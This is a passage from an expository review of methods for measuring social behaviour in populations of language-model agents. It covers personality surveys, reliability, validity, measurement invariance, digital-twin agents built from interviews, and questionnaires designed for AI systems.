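# Measuring Social Behaviour in Populations of AI Agents: Surveys, Metrics and Their Validity

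## What is measured in an agent population, and what makes a measure valid

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to decide what to do. The program gives the model a written description of the situation and turns the model's reply into an action, such as a message to another agent, a vote or a payment. An agent population is a set of AI agents that act in a shared setting and can affect one another. Researchers study these populations with instruments such as questionnaires, economic games and schemes for coding conversations. An instrument is a fixed procedure that turns answers or behaviour into a score.

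Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran an experiment that shows the range of things one can measure. They set up eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, as a committee with $10 million to divide among education, healthcare, green spaces, infrastructure and economic development. Four copies received a private brief with education-oriented data, and the other four received data on wellbeing, green space and mental health. The copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only within their own group of four. Before and after these conversations, each agent split 100 percentage points among the five areas and filled in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Afterwards, each agent also predicted how named other agents would split the money. Agents in a control condition held the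 same briefs but never talked.

### Two purposes

Some researchers use agents as stand-ins for people when experiments with people would be costly, slow or unethical. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) examines this practice. Because these studies make claims about people, they need evidence from people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve models through five games with published human results. In one, a public goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round and choose how much to put into a shared pool. People contribute about half at first and less as the game goes on. First-round contributions were statistically equivalent to the human figure in eight of eleven models, but no model matched it in the final round. A researcher who checked only the first round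 would have accepted most of these populations as substitutes for people.

Other researchers study agents as systems in their own right. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that a society of agents is neither a larger collection of individual agents nor a simulation of human society. Suppose the agents in a prediction market all copy the earliest bets. If the agents are standing in for human traders, this is an error unless people copy early bets to the same degree. For the operator of a market where agents really trade, the copying itself is the finding, and it hardly matters what people would have done. The operator needs to know whether the copying recurs and whether it will appear outside the test.

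In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) argues that more ambitious claims need stronger evidence. If agents are meant to simulate people, their aggregate results must correspond to data from a well-defined human population. A study that compares human and model scores directly must also show that the instrument works the same way in both. A study that only describes one model's behaviour doesn't need that comparison, but it still needs evidence that the scores are stable and that the items relate to one another as intended.

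### Agents, pairs and populations

In the budget experiment, an allocation is a measurement of one agent, and a prediction error is a measurement of a pair. The average error was 4.18 percentage points when agents predicted a member of their own group and 7.10 when they predicted someone in the other group. For the whole population, Zheng and colleagues calculated the share of words that agents' statements had in common within groups minus the share in common between groups. This separation score rose from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30.

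One cannot determine a population's properties from a single agent. Suppose eight agents give opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and one answers 0.8. If the other seven also answer 0.8, the population is in consensus. If three of them answer 0.8 and four answer 0.2, it is split into two camps. The first agent's answer is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the population is polarised. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2013) treats polarisation as a description of how attitudes are distributed across a population, and distinguishes ten senses of the word.

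*Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) requires a measure of polarisation to be zero at consensus and highest when half the population sits at each extreme. Between those two points, reasonable measures give different results. For example, a population with four agents at 0.3 and four at 0.7 has the same standard deviation, 0.2, as one with six agents at 0.5, one at 0.1 and one at 0.9. The distance between the most extreme opinions is 0.4 in the first population and 0.8 in the second, but only the first is split into two equal camps. *SimPol* (2026), a study of political beliefs in European countries, lists dispersion, spread, divergence between groups and balance of group sizes as separate measures for this reason. A report that agents "polarised" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used.

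Testing agents one at a time does not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which individually unbiased agents developed strong collective biases when they interacted.

### From a construct to a claim

A construct is the property that an instrument is meant to measure, such as trust, cooperativeness or polarisation. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they choose indicators, such as answers or allocations, and a rule that turns them into a score. They then use the score to make a claim about the construct. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes how psychologists build a personality test this way. They start from a theory of the trait, write items for a defined population, collect answers from a sample and estimate how strongly each item relates to the trait. They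 revise the items and repeat the process before they score individuals. The scores are meaningful for the population on which the psychologists calibrated the test.

Suppose someone wants to show that conversation polarised the budget committee. The indicator might be the percentage of the budget each agent gives to education, and the score might be the gap between the two groups' averages. The briefs alone could produce such a gap, so the control condition is needed to separate their effect from that of conversation. Education could also be the wrong indicator if the groups actually divided over green spaces. Even a sound score from eight copies of one model would be weak evidence for a claim about a population of different models.

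The prediction errors illustrate a less obvious failure. Agents predicted their own group better, but they had talked with those peers and had no information about the other group, so the difference may not reflect social understanding. Zheng and colleagues therefore call it an "exposed-peer predictive advantage" and name equal access to information as the next control to run.

### Reliability and validity

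Reliability is the consistency of scores across items, repetitions or raters. Researchers check it by giving the same test twice (test-retest reliability), giving equivalent versions of a test (parallel forms) and comparing the items with one another (internal consistency). Where people or language models rate behaviour, researchers also compare the scores that different raters give.

The budget experiment shows why repeating a measurement matters. Agents in the control condition had no conversations, yet their BFI-10 scores moved by 0.76 points between the two administrations, summed over five traits. The change came from randomness in the model's choice of words; when Zheng and colleagues switched the randomness off, the control agents' scores stayed the same. The scores of agents that had talked moved by 1.68 points, and randomness alone could account for nearly half of that. In another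 control, agents wrote private reflections for 30 rounds without a partner and their scores moved by 1.45 points, so much of the rest may come from writing a lot of text. The difference between talking and solitary writing was too small to distinguish from chance.

Switching off the randomness guarantees the same answer to the same prompt, but rewording the prompt may still change the answer. Behaviour in games can also depend on how the prompt is written. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the prompt listed two actions, without changing the rules, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

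A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Sühr and colleagues prefer a stricter definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and co-authors, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. This is hard to establish even for people. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that working memory was separate from short-term memory, and the supporting experiments took decades. It is at least as hard to establish whether a language model has anything that should be called trust or extraversion.

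In practice, researchers gather several kinds of evidence of validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) puts the most weight on ecological validity, because a test is of little use if its scores do not match what the model does in real tasks.

| Evidence | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the construct | A trust scale covers promises and secrets as well as loans |
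| Structural | Whether answers group together as the theory predicts | Trust items vary together, and separately from items on talkativeness |
| Convergent | Whether the score agrees with measures of the same or a related construct | Two different trust scales rank the agents alike |
| Discriminant | Whether the score stays distinct from measures of other constructs | Trust scores do more than track the length of replies |
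| Predictive | Whether the score forecasts later behaviour | Trust scores forecast how much agents send to a partner in a later game |
| Ecological | Whether the score matches behaviour in realistic settings | Jung and colleagues compare sexism scores with the reference letters that models write |

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of studies that use language models as measuring tools, found that researchers rely mostly on convergent evidence. Such evidence is weak on its own, because two instruments with the same flaw will agree. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a new intelligence benchmark whose scores correlate with scores on older ones. The scores might all reflect how much computation went into training each model.

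Internal consistency has a standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with k items,

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)]

The variances are taken across respondents. When the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. But a high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a scale has two sets of five items, and each item has a variance of 1. Items correlate at 0.6 within each set and not at all between sets. The item variances add up to 10, the total score has a variance of 34, and alpha is 0.78. Many researchers would accept that alpha, even though the scale mixes two unrelated constructs.

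Alpha also does not identify what the items share. If some respondents tend to agree with any statement and others do not, items worded in the same direction will correlate for that reason alone. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that language models' answers can have an acceptable alpha without fitting the intended traits.

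Alpha also assumes that respondents differ from one another. Eight identical copies of an agent with the randomness switched off give identical answers, so the variance of the total score is zero and alpha is undefined. Jung and colleagues left alpha out of their evaluation of 17 models because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of individuals.

### When two groups' scores are comparable

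Any comparison of agents with people, or of one model with another, rests on an assumption about how answers arise. The simplest version is the one-factor model:

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a respondent's score on item i and ξ is the respondent's level of the trait. The loading λᵢ is how many points the item score rises for each unit of the trait. The intercept τᵢ is the expected score at a trait level of zero, and εᵢ is error. Sühr and colleagues report standardised loadings for an open-mindedness item about being inventive. The loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 repetitions with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The squared standardised loading is the share of variation in the answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for the people and about 6% for the model.

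An instrument has measurement invariance across two groups if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test weaker forms in order. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which lets researchers compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and researchers can compare the groups' averages only if it holds.

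A difference in intercepts can make equally trusting groups score differently. If people and agents both have a trust level of 2 and a loading of 0.5, but the intercept is 2 for people and 3 for agents, perhaps because the agents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, then the people average 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and the agents average 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The agents look one point more trusting on a five-point scale. The same intercepts can also hide a real difference. If the agents' trust level were 0, they would average 3, the same as the people.

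To test for invariance, researchers force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across groups, and check how much worse the model fits. By a common rule, the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit, should fall by no more than 0.01 at each step. In a survey of how students rely on AI, *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), the index never changed by more than 0.002, so comparing the averages of men and women was legitimate. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied the procedure to men and women simulated by a language model. Equal loadings lowered the index by 0.001, but equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.021, about twice the limit. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with their "digital twins", agents that a model builds from a person's data, and found that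 even configural results varied with the model and the data in the prompt.

Not everyone accepts scalar invariance as a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that Christian Welzel, who created the human values index it draws on, rejects strict invariance, and that the index fails the scalar test across countries. The problem therefore arises with human respondents too, but it still matters because a gap between averages remains ambiguous wherever the intercepts may differ.

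Testing the same agents before and after an event, as Zheng and colleagues did, avoids part of the difficulty, because an intercept that stays constant cancels out of the difference. But if thirty rounds of conversation make an agent more willing to agree with any statement, its intercept has moved, and the shift will look like a change in personality.

Researchers have taken four main approaches to these problems. Some adapt surveys designed for people, which come with established theory and human scores for comparison. Others write surveys for AI systems, with items about situations and conduct that these systems encounter. A third group scores outcomes. *Emergence World* (2026), for example, uses eleven indicators of how a simulated world fares. A fourth group measures interaction between agents, such as who influences whom, how opinions spread and what networks form.

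## The case for giving agents surveys designed for people

Researchers who give agents surveys designed for people want to build on existing research with human respondents. The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans about subjects including religion, race and public spending since 1972. Psychologists have tested questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience) in many cultures, and have compared the scores with school results, job performance and health. Researchers know from such studies which items should vary together and what the scores should predict, so they can check an agent's answers against these patterns.

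Established surveys also come with human answers, so researchers comparing agents with people don't have to collect their own. Agents are also cheap to question, which makes large samples practical. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) collected 523,750 answers from each model whose personality they measured.

The more careful supporters don't assume that a test validated on people works on a language model. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Gregory Serapio-García says his team's method can validate a given test for AI systems and check how well it predicts their behaviour. On this view, a human questionnaire is a good first candidate because psychologists already know how to check whether it works.

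### Giving a survey to an agent

A researcher first decides whose answers to ask for. The model answers as itself by default, but the prompt can give it a persona to portray, described by a few demographic facts or the transcript of a long interview. An agent in a running simulation also has a stored memory of what has happened to it.

The researcher then chooses between a fresh and a continuing context. In a fresh context, each item goes to the model in a separate prompt, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. In a continuing context, the model sees its previous answers, as a person filling in a form would. Serapio-García and colleagues used a fresh prompt for every item, which rules out order effects but doesn't reflect how an agent that remembers its conversations operates.

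A model may favour the first option, or a particular letter, regardless of the item's content. To test for this, researchers reverse the order of the options or replace numbers with letters, and check whether the answers still depend on the content. They also repeat and reword each question to separate random variation from the effect of phrasing.

A researcher can let the model write text and extract the chosen option from it or, with some models, read the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the model assigns the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.15. The most probable option is 4. The average weighted by probability is 3.33 / 0.90 = 3.7, where 0.90 is the total probability of the five options. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options by probability, which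 makes the results reproducible. They acknowledge that generated text might give a more realistic estimate of a model's behaviour, since that is how people normally use these models.

In the example, the remaining 0.10 is the probability of other words, some of which may begin a refusal, such as a statement that an AI has no personality. Ranking the five options would produce a score even if refusals had a probability of 0.90. A researcher who reads generated text will see the refusals and can report how many there were. Dropping refusals without counting them is risky, because models probably refuse some items more often than others.

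Researchers score the agent's answers by the rules of the original test. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates less of the trait, so on a five-point scale the researcher subtracts the answer from 6. An agent that answers 2 to "is reserved" scores 4 for extraversion on that item. The trait score is usually the average of its item scores.

### A personality test on 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of whether human personality inventories work on language models. A peer-reviewed version of their paper, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, of which GPT-4o was the most capable. Each model took two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, and 11 tests of related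 properties such as aggression and creativity.

Reliability statistics depend on variation between respondents, and a single model is only one respondent, so the researchers varied the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies, containing lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response scale, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a respondent.

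Instruction-trained models had far better reliability and convergent validity than base models, which are trained only to continue text. For the instruction-trained version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, the reliability statistics were in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base version of the same size, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Convergent validity, measured as the correlation between scores on the two inventories, was 0.00 in the largest base Llama 2 model and 0.82 in its chat version. The highest average correlation was 0.90, for GPT-4o and the largest instruction-trained PaLM model.

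For discriminant validity, the researchers required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, but GPT-4o mini reached only 0.38 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.28. In the two models that fell short, a score for one trait partly reflected the others. In the larger instruction-trained models, the scores related to outside measures much as they do in people. Higher agreeableness went with less aggression, for example, and higher openness with more creativity.

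All of these checks compare one questionnaire with another, so Serapio-García and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with what the models wrote. They built prompts from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set each trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of 12 models, the level in the prompt correlated at 0.80 or more with the questionnaire score. The largest model of each of four families then wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and a separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

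The comparison with people favours the models, because a prompt that describes someone as extremely talkative affects both the questionnaire answers and the posts, and produces more extreme differences than exist among ordinary volunteers. The experiment is good evidence that a questionnaire can detect a personality specified in a prompt, and that this personality also appears in the model's writing. It is much weaker evidence about agents without a personality prompt, or about how an agent behaves over a long conversation.

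### From invented characters to real people

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and co-authors interviewed the 25 agents of Smallville, a simulated town whose residents made plans, remembered events and talked to one another. After two simulated days, the researchers asked each agent whether it knew about a Valentine's Day party, whether it knew who was running for mayor, and whether it knew each of the other residents. From the answers about other residents, they calculated network density, the share of possible acquaintances that existed, which rose from 0.167 to 0.74 during the simulation. Six of the 453 answers about knowing other agents were hallucinated, meaning that the model had made them up.

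Questions about knowledge suit a simulation because researchers can check the answers against its records. Answers about opinions and character are harder to check. One hundred people compared interview answers from four versions of the agent software and from human authors. Such comparisons test how believable an answer is, but nobody could establish whether an answer about opinions or character was correct, because the residents were fictional.

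In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) removed this difficulty by modelling real people. They recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project, with questions on life history, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered the GSS and the 44-item personality inventory, played five economic games for money and took part in five social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

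To create an agent, the researchers put a participant's whole transcript into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They compared these agents with two simpler kinds, one given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology, and the other given a short paragraph the participant had written to describe themselves.

### What the 85% figure means

People do not always give the same answer twice, and Park and colleagues did not expect an agent to predict a person better than that person's own earlier answers would. They therefore divided the agent's accuracy by the participant's consistency over the two weeks:

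normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / participant's retest accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85

The agents chose the same option as their participants on about 69% of the GSS questions. Agents given only demographic facts had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, and those given a self-description had 0.70. Using the interview instead raised normalised accuracy by 14 to 15 points.

Guessing produces some correct answers, so even a guesser has a normalised accuracy above zero. In a 2026 revision of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, random guessing was right 35.2% of the time and participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, so a guesser would have a normalised accuracy of 0.352 / 0.795 = 0.44. Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. If someone answers yes to a question with a probability of 0.9 on each occasion, two of their answers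 agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent that always says yes is right with a probability of 0.9, so its normalised accuracy on that question is 0.9 / 0.82 = 1.10.

For the revision, the researchers removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview. They also ran every comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added agents that received a participant's other survey answers. The table gives the percentage of GSS answers that each kind of agent predicted correctly.

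| Information about the participant | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Participant's own retest | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The main finding held after both changes. Better information also mattered more than the better model, since GPT-4o with an interview was more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts.

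The claim that interviews are especially valuable held up less well. In a 2024 exploratory test on 100 participants, agents built from survey and game answers had a normalised accuracy of 0.76, and Park and colleagues concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys. That test hid every answer in the same category as the question. The revision hid only the questions the model was answering, and the difference between survey and interview agents almost disappeared. How well surveys compare with interviews therefore depends partly on how closely the available survey answers resemble the question.

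A two-hour interview also contains more than the model needs. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that participants directly answer about one GSS question in ten during the interview, and say enough to infer the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to report having a supervisor at work.

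Richer information did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, interview agents' predictions of participants' choices were off by 0.28 on average, and demographic agents' by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. In the five experiments, the effects measured with interview agents correlated with the human effects at over 0.9, but were typically about five times as large. A researcher who used these effect sizes to plan a human experiment would recruit far too few people.

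Given these results, the 85% figure is evidence that agents can predict how particular people answer surveys, but not that they can predict choices with money at stake. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a brief on the original study, also cautioned that the technology was still some way from reliable use. There is also a commercial interest to consider, since Park and two co-authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The data collection and first analyses came before the company, and the revision came after it.

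The agents also cost money to create. Participants who finished both waves received $90 each before bonuses, or about $95,000 in total. The agents save money when researchers reuse them for many later questions.

### Surveys during a simulation

The 1,052 agents answered alone, so they were not an agent population. Other researchers put agents based on survey or census data into shared settings. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of Canadian AI policy, cites simulations of a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and of team formation at a job fair. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, gave agents ages, occupations and education levels according to a fixed demographic distribution. An agent that predicts a person's answers well in isolation may still change its mind in conversation when that person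 would not. Testing this would require comparing agents with people who had had similar conversations.

Researchers can directly measure change within a simulation. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) interviewed agents before and after a simulation and repeated the questions in each interview. It interpreted answers that stayed the same across repetitions as firmer beliefs or preferences than answers that varied.

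As with the budget committee, researchers need a control condition to show that an event caused a difference between the two interviews. Suppose the trust scores of agents who witness a fraud drop from 3.8 to 3.1, and those of agents in an otherwise identical simulation without the fraud drop from 3.8 to 3.6. The estimated effect of the fraud is −0.7 − (−0.2) = −0.5. Researchers need to run several simulations of each kind to find out whether a gap of that size could arise by chance.

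This design is easier to use with agents than with people. A person remembers the first questionnaire, and answering it may influence what they do next. With an agent, a researcher can save a copy, question the copy and then delete it, so the interview doesn't affect the simulation. Researchers can also do this after every round, whereas so many surveys would exhaust human volunteers.

An agent's memory system makes changes in its survey answers harder to interpret. In *Lyfe Agents*, the software began an interview by selecting the 15 memories most relevant to the first question and summarising them for the agent. After a simulated election, many of those memories would concern the election. A changed answer might mean that the agent will act differently in future, or only that the question retrieved memories of recent conversations. Asking the same questions in a different order, or again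 after some unrelated events, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the answers have to reveal

A survey designed for people is useful for studying agents only if an agent's answers carry information about the agent or the person it portrays. When the survey is about the agent itself, differences between agents' answers should come from something that also affects what they do outside the survey. For example, an operator who surveys trading agents about caution needs the agents that give cautious answers to take fewer risks when they trade.

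An agent that portrays a specific person has to answer as that person would, not just as the model would for anybody. Park and colleagues tested this with a method from Peng and co-authors, who had criticised such "digital twins". Park's team compared the agents' answers with the participants' own and with generic answers, which the model gave without any information about the participant. Agents given demographic facts agreed with the generic answers 75% of the time and with the participant only 61%. Demographic agents can therefore score well above chance on a survey while revealing little about the people they are supposed to represent. When agents were given both the participant's interview and their other survey answers, agreement with the generic answers fell to 64% and agreement with the participant rose to 73%.

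A related test measured whether agents leaned towards a demographic stereotype. The answers of agents given a self-description were 15.6 percentage points closer to the prediction from demographic facts than to the participant's real answers. The answers of agents given the interview and survey answers were 3.6 points closer to the participant's real answers than to the demographic prediction. Even these agents varied less than the people they represented, so accurate predictions for individuals do not guarantee a realistic population.

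## The case for instruments designed for AI systems

When an agent portrays a real person, researchers can compare its answers with that person's. An agent that answers as itself has no human counterpart, so its score on a test designed for humans is harder to interpret. Sühr and colleagues compare such a score to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number doesn't mean what it would for a person.

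Sühr and colleagues argue that psychologists calibrate a test on people, so its items may not relate to the trait in the same way for a language model. The trait itself may not carry over either, because the Big Five summarise how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and models may differ from one another in other ways. They claim that a model's score has no established meaning until someone shows measurement invariance between models and people. They don't claim that models lack personality, which they think nobody can prove.

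They also reject a common substitute for that evidence, the similarity between a model's average scores and human ones. In one reference sample, human averages on a Big Five test lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model can score near the middle of the scale without having any trait. If it answers 4 to every item, it scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, for an average of 3. A score far from the human average wouldn't refute the claim that the model has a personality either, because researchers could say it has a different one.

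### The demonstration with GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five test 100 times, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. They extracted five components using principal component analysis, which finds sets of items whose answers vary together, and matched these components to the five traits. They treated a loading of at least 0.3 as high. In the human data, the item about being inventive, discussed earlier, had a high loading only on open-mindedness. In the GPT-4 data, it had no high loadings. It loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness, 0.24 on neuroticism and −0.21 on conscientiousness, so it was about as closely related to the model's "neuroticism" as to the trait it should measure.

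The demonstration has weaknesses. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, and they counted refusals as neutral answers. They compared loadings but did not run a formal test of invariance. A bigger problem is that the human answers came from different people, whereas the model's came from one model answering repeatedly. If GPT-4 had a stable level of open-mindedness, that level would be the same in all 100 repetitions and could not explain any of the variation between them. GPT-4 could therefore show low loadings whether or not it has a stable personality.

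Sühr and colleagues partly answer this objection. They report that invariance also failed when they created variation with personas or by setting the model's first answer at random. Still, the evidence better supports checking every human test on every model than ruling such tests out. Serapio-García and colleagues ran such checks and found that two inventories agreed closely in their best models.

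### Items that presuppose a human life

Some items seem unsuitable whatever the statistics show. "I like to go to parties", for example, presupposes a body and a social life. An agent that agrees may be reflecting how people in its training data talk about parties. It is also unclear what the agent would do differently if it disagreed. The objection is weaker for an agent with a persona, because the item then concerns the person it portrays.

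Lin recommends keeping the core of a construct and removing whatever depends on human experience. For example, conscientiousness in people involves effortful self-discipline, and the nearest equivalent in a language model might be following instructions meticulously and organising answers systematically. Lin would name the new construct after the behaviour, perhaps "response-organisation tendency", and keep the human name only if researchers had shown that the two measurements were equivalent.

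Refusals are another sign that human tests fit AI models poorly. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave three human personality tests to eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. When the models could answer freely, they refused 46% to 54% of the questions, depending on the test. The researchers suspect that they refused because the questions ask them to describe themselves.

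### Designing a questionnaire for agents

An alternative is to start from what agents do. For *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 408 records of eight models carrying out everyday tasks, such as advising a parent on limiting a child's tablet use. Three researchers and three language models read all the records and proposed 716 ways in which the agents differed, and the team merged these into 23. One of the 23 is whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, at both stages or never.

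The team then labelled records from 17 new tasks. Using these labels, a simple classifier identified which of two models had produced a record with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With labels for ten human values, its accuracy was 72.8%. Some of the difference may come from the labelling, since the LLM judges agreed with one another much less about human values. Accuracy with a separate list of agent actions was 87.2%, which also suggests that categories drawn from agents' conduct capture differences that human values miss.

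Once researchers have a construct, they write items about situations that agents encounter. Lin prefers scenarios with observable choices to abstract statements about oneself, and advises against copying published items because they may be in a model's training data. Researchers should also balance the questionnaire, with as many reverse-keyed items as ordinary ones and each set of options in both orders. Balancing matters a great deal if response bias accounts for over 80% of the variance in models' answers, as a study of 56 models cited in *GYROval* found.

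Next, researchers reword the items and repeat the questionnaire. Lin suggests repeating it until the 95% confidence interval for the average score is no wider than, say, ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the number of runs n must satisfy

1.96 × 0.5 / √n ≤ 0.2

which requires 25 runs. The researchers then check whether the items group together as intended. For internal consistency, Lin prefers a statistic called McDonald's omega to Cronbach's alpha, because alpha assumes that every item is equally related to the trait.

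Here is an invented example of a short scale for an agent's trust in its peers. Sühr and colleagues list trust among the human traits that may be meaningless for language models, so the scale measures only how readily an agent relies on a peer's claim without checking it. The agent rates how likely it is to take each action, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| Situation | Action | Keying |
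|---|---|---|
| A peer reports that a supplier has cut its price. | Place the order without looking up the price | Ordinary |
| A peer reports that its half of a shared file is finished. | Inspect that half before building on it | Reverse |
| A peer promises to pay next round for goods delivered now. | Deliver the goods without checking its payment record | Ordinary |
| A peer summarises a document that every agent can read. | Read the document before voting on it | Reverse |

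An agent that answers 5, 1, 5 and 1 scores 5, the highest possible. An agent that answers 4 to every item scores 3, the same as an agent with moderate trust, so researchers should also look at the ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately.

The scale could still measure thoroughness instead of trust in peers. An agent that checks everything will get a low score even if it trusts its peers as much as any other source. To check for this, researchers could rewrite the situations so that the claims come from the agent's own earlier notes. An agent that scores 2 for peers and 4 for its notes is wary of peers in particular, while one that scores 2 for both is just thorough.

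Finally, the researchers would put the agents in a shared task and count how often each acts on a peer's report without checking it. This step is needed even when the questionnaire is written for AI systems, because the study of 25 models mentioned earlier used such a questionnaire and found a gap between self-report and behaviour.

### Two instruments that researchers have built

Lee and colleagues introduced TRAIT, a personality test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They began with 71 items from two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 descriptions of personality and to write five scenarios for each, using a large database of everyday situations. In one scenario, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead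 of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options indicate high extraversion and two indicate low. Two psychologists labelled a sample of 200 items, and their labels matched the intended ones 97.5% of the time.

The table compares TRAIT's Big Five questions with a human Big Five inventory (BFI) and an earlier set of yes/no questions written by a language model. The figures are averages over the eight models.

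| | Human BFI | Earlier AI-written test | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in free text | 53.9% | 41.7% | 3.1% |
| Answers that change with option order | 62.0% | 36.7% | 33.5% |
| Answers that change with paraphrasing | 22.9% | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Answers that change with the instructions | 37.2% | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| Scores that move as prompted | 45.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

The last row shows whether telling a model to be high or low on a trait moved its score accordingly. TRAIT did best on this test and almost eliminated refusals, but it was no more robust to paraphrasing than the human inventory, and a third of its answers still changed when the options were reordered.

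TRAIT also shows why a single item is a poor guide to a model. For more than half of the descriptions of extraversion, the models gave "high" answers in two or three of the five scenarios and "low" answers in the rest. TRAIT changes the format of the test, but it still measures human traits, mostly with scenarios about human lives. It therefore does not address Sühr and colleagues' doubt about whether these traits are the right ones for models.

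*GYROval* also borrows its constructs from research on people. Its 224 scenarios cover two dimensions of cultural values, sacred versus secular and obedient versus emancipative. Each scenario has two legitimate courses of action, and the score is the share of choices on the secular or emancipative side. There is one scenario for each combination of seven themes, eight aspects of the values and four roles, in which the model advises, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf or judges someone else's conduct. Twenty models answered every scenario at least 30 times, and eleven also did so in Russian and with a different randomness setting.

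The developers mainly wanted to know whether models kept the same ranking when conditions changed. They measured this with Kendall's W, which without ties is

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

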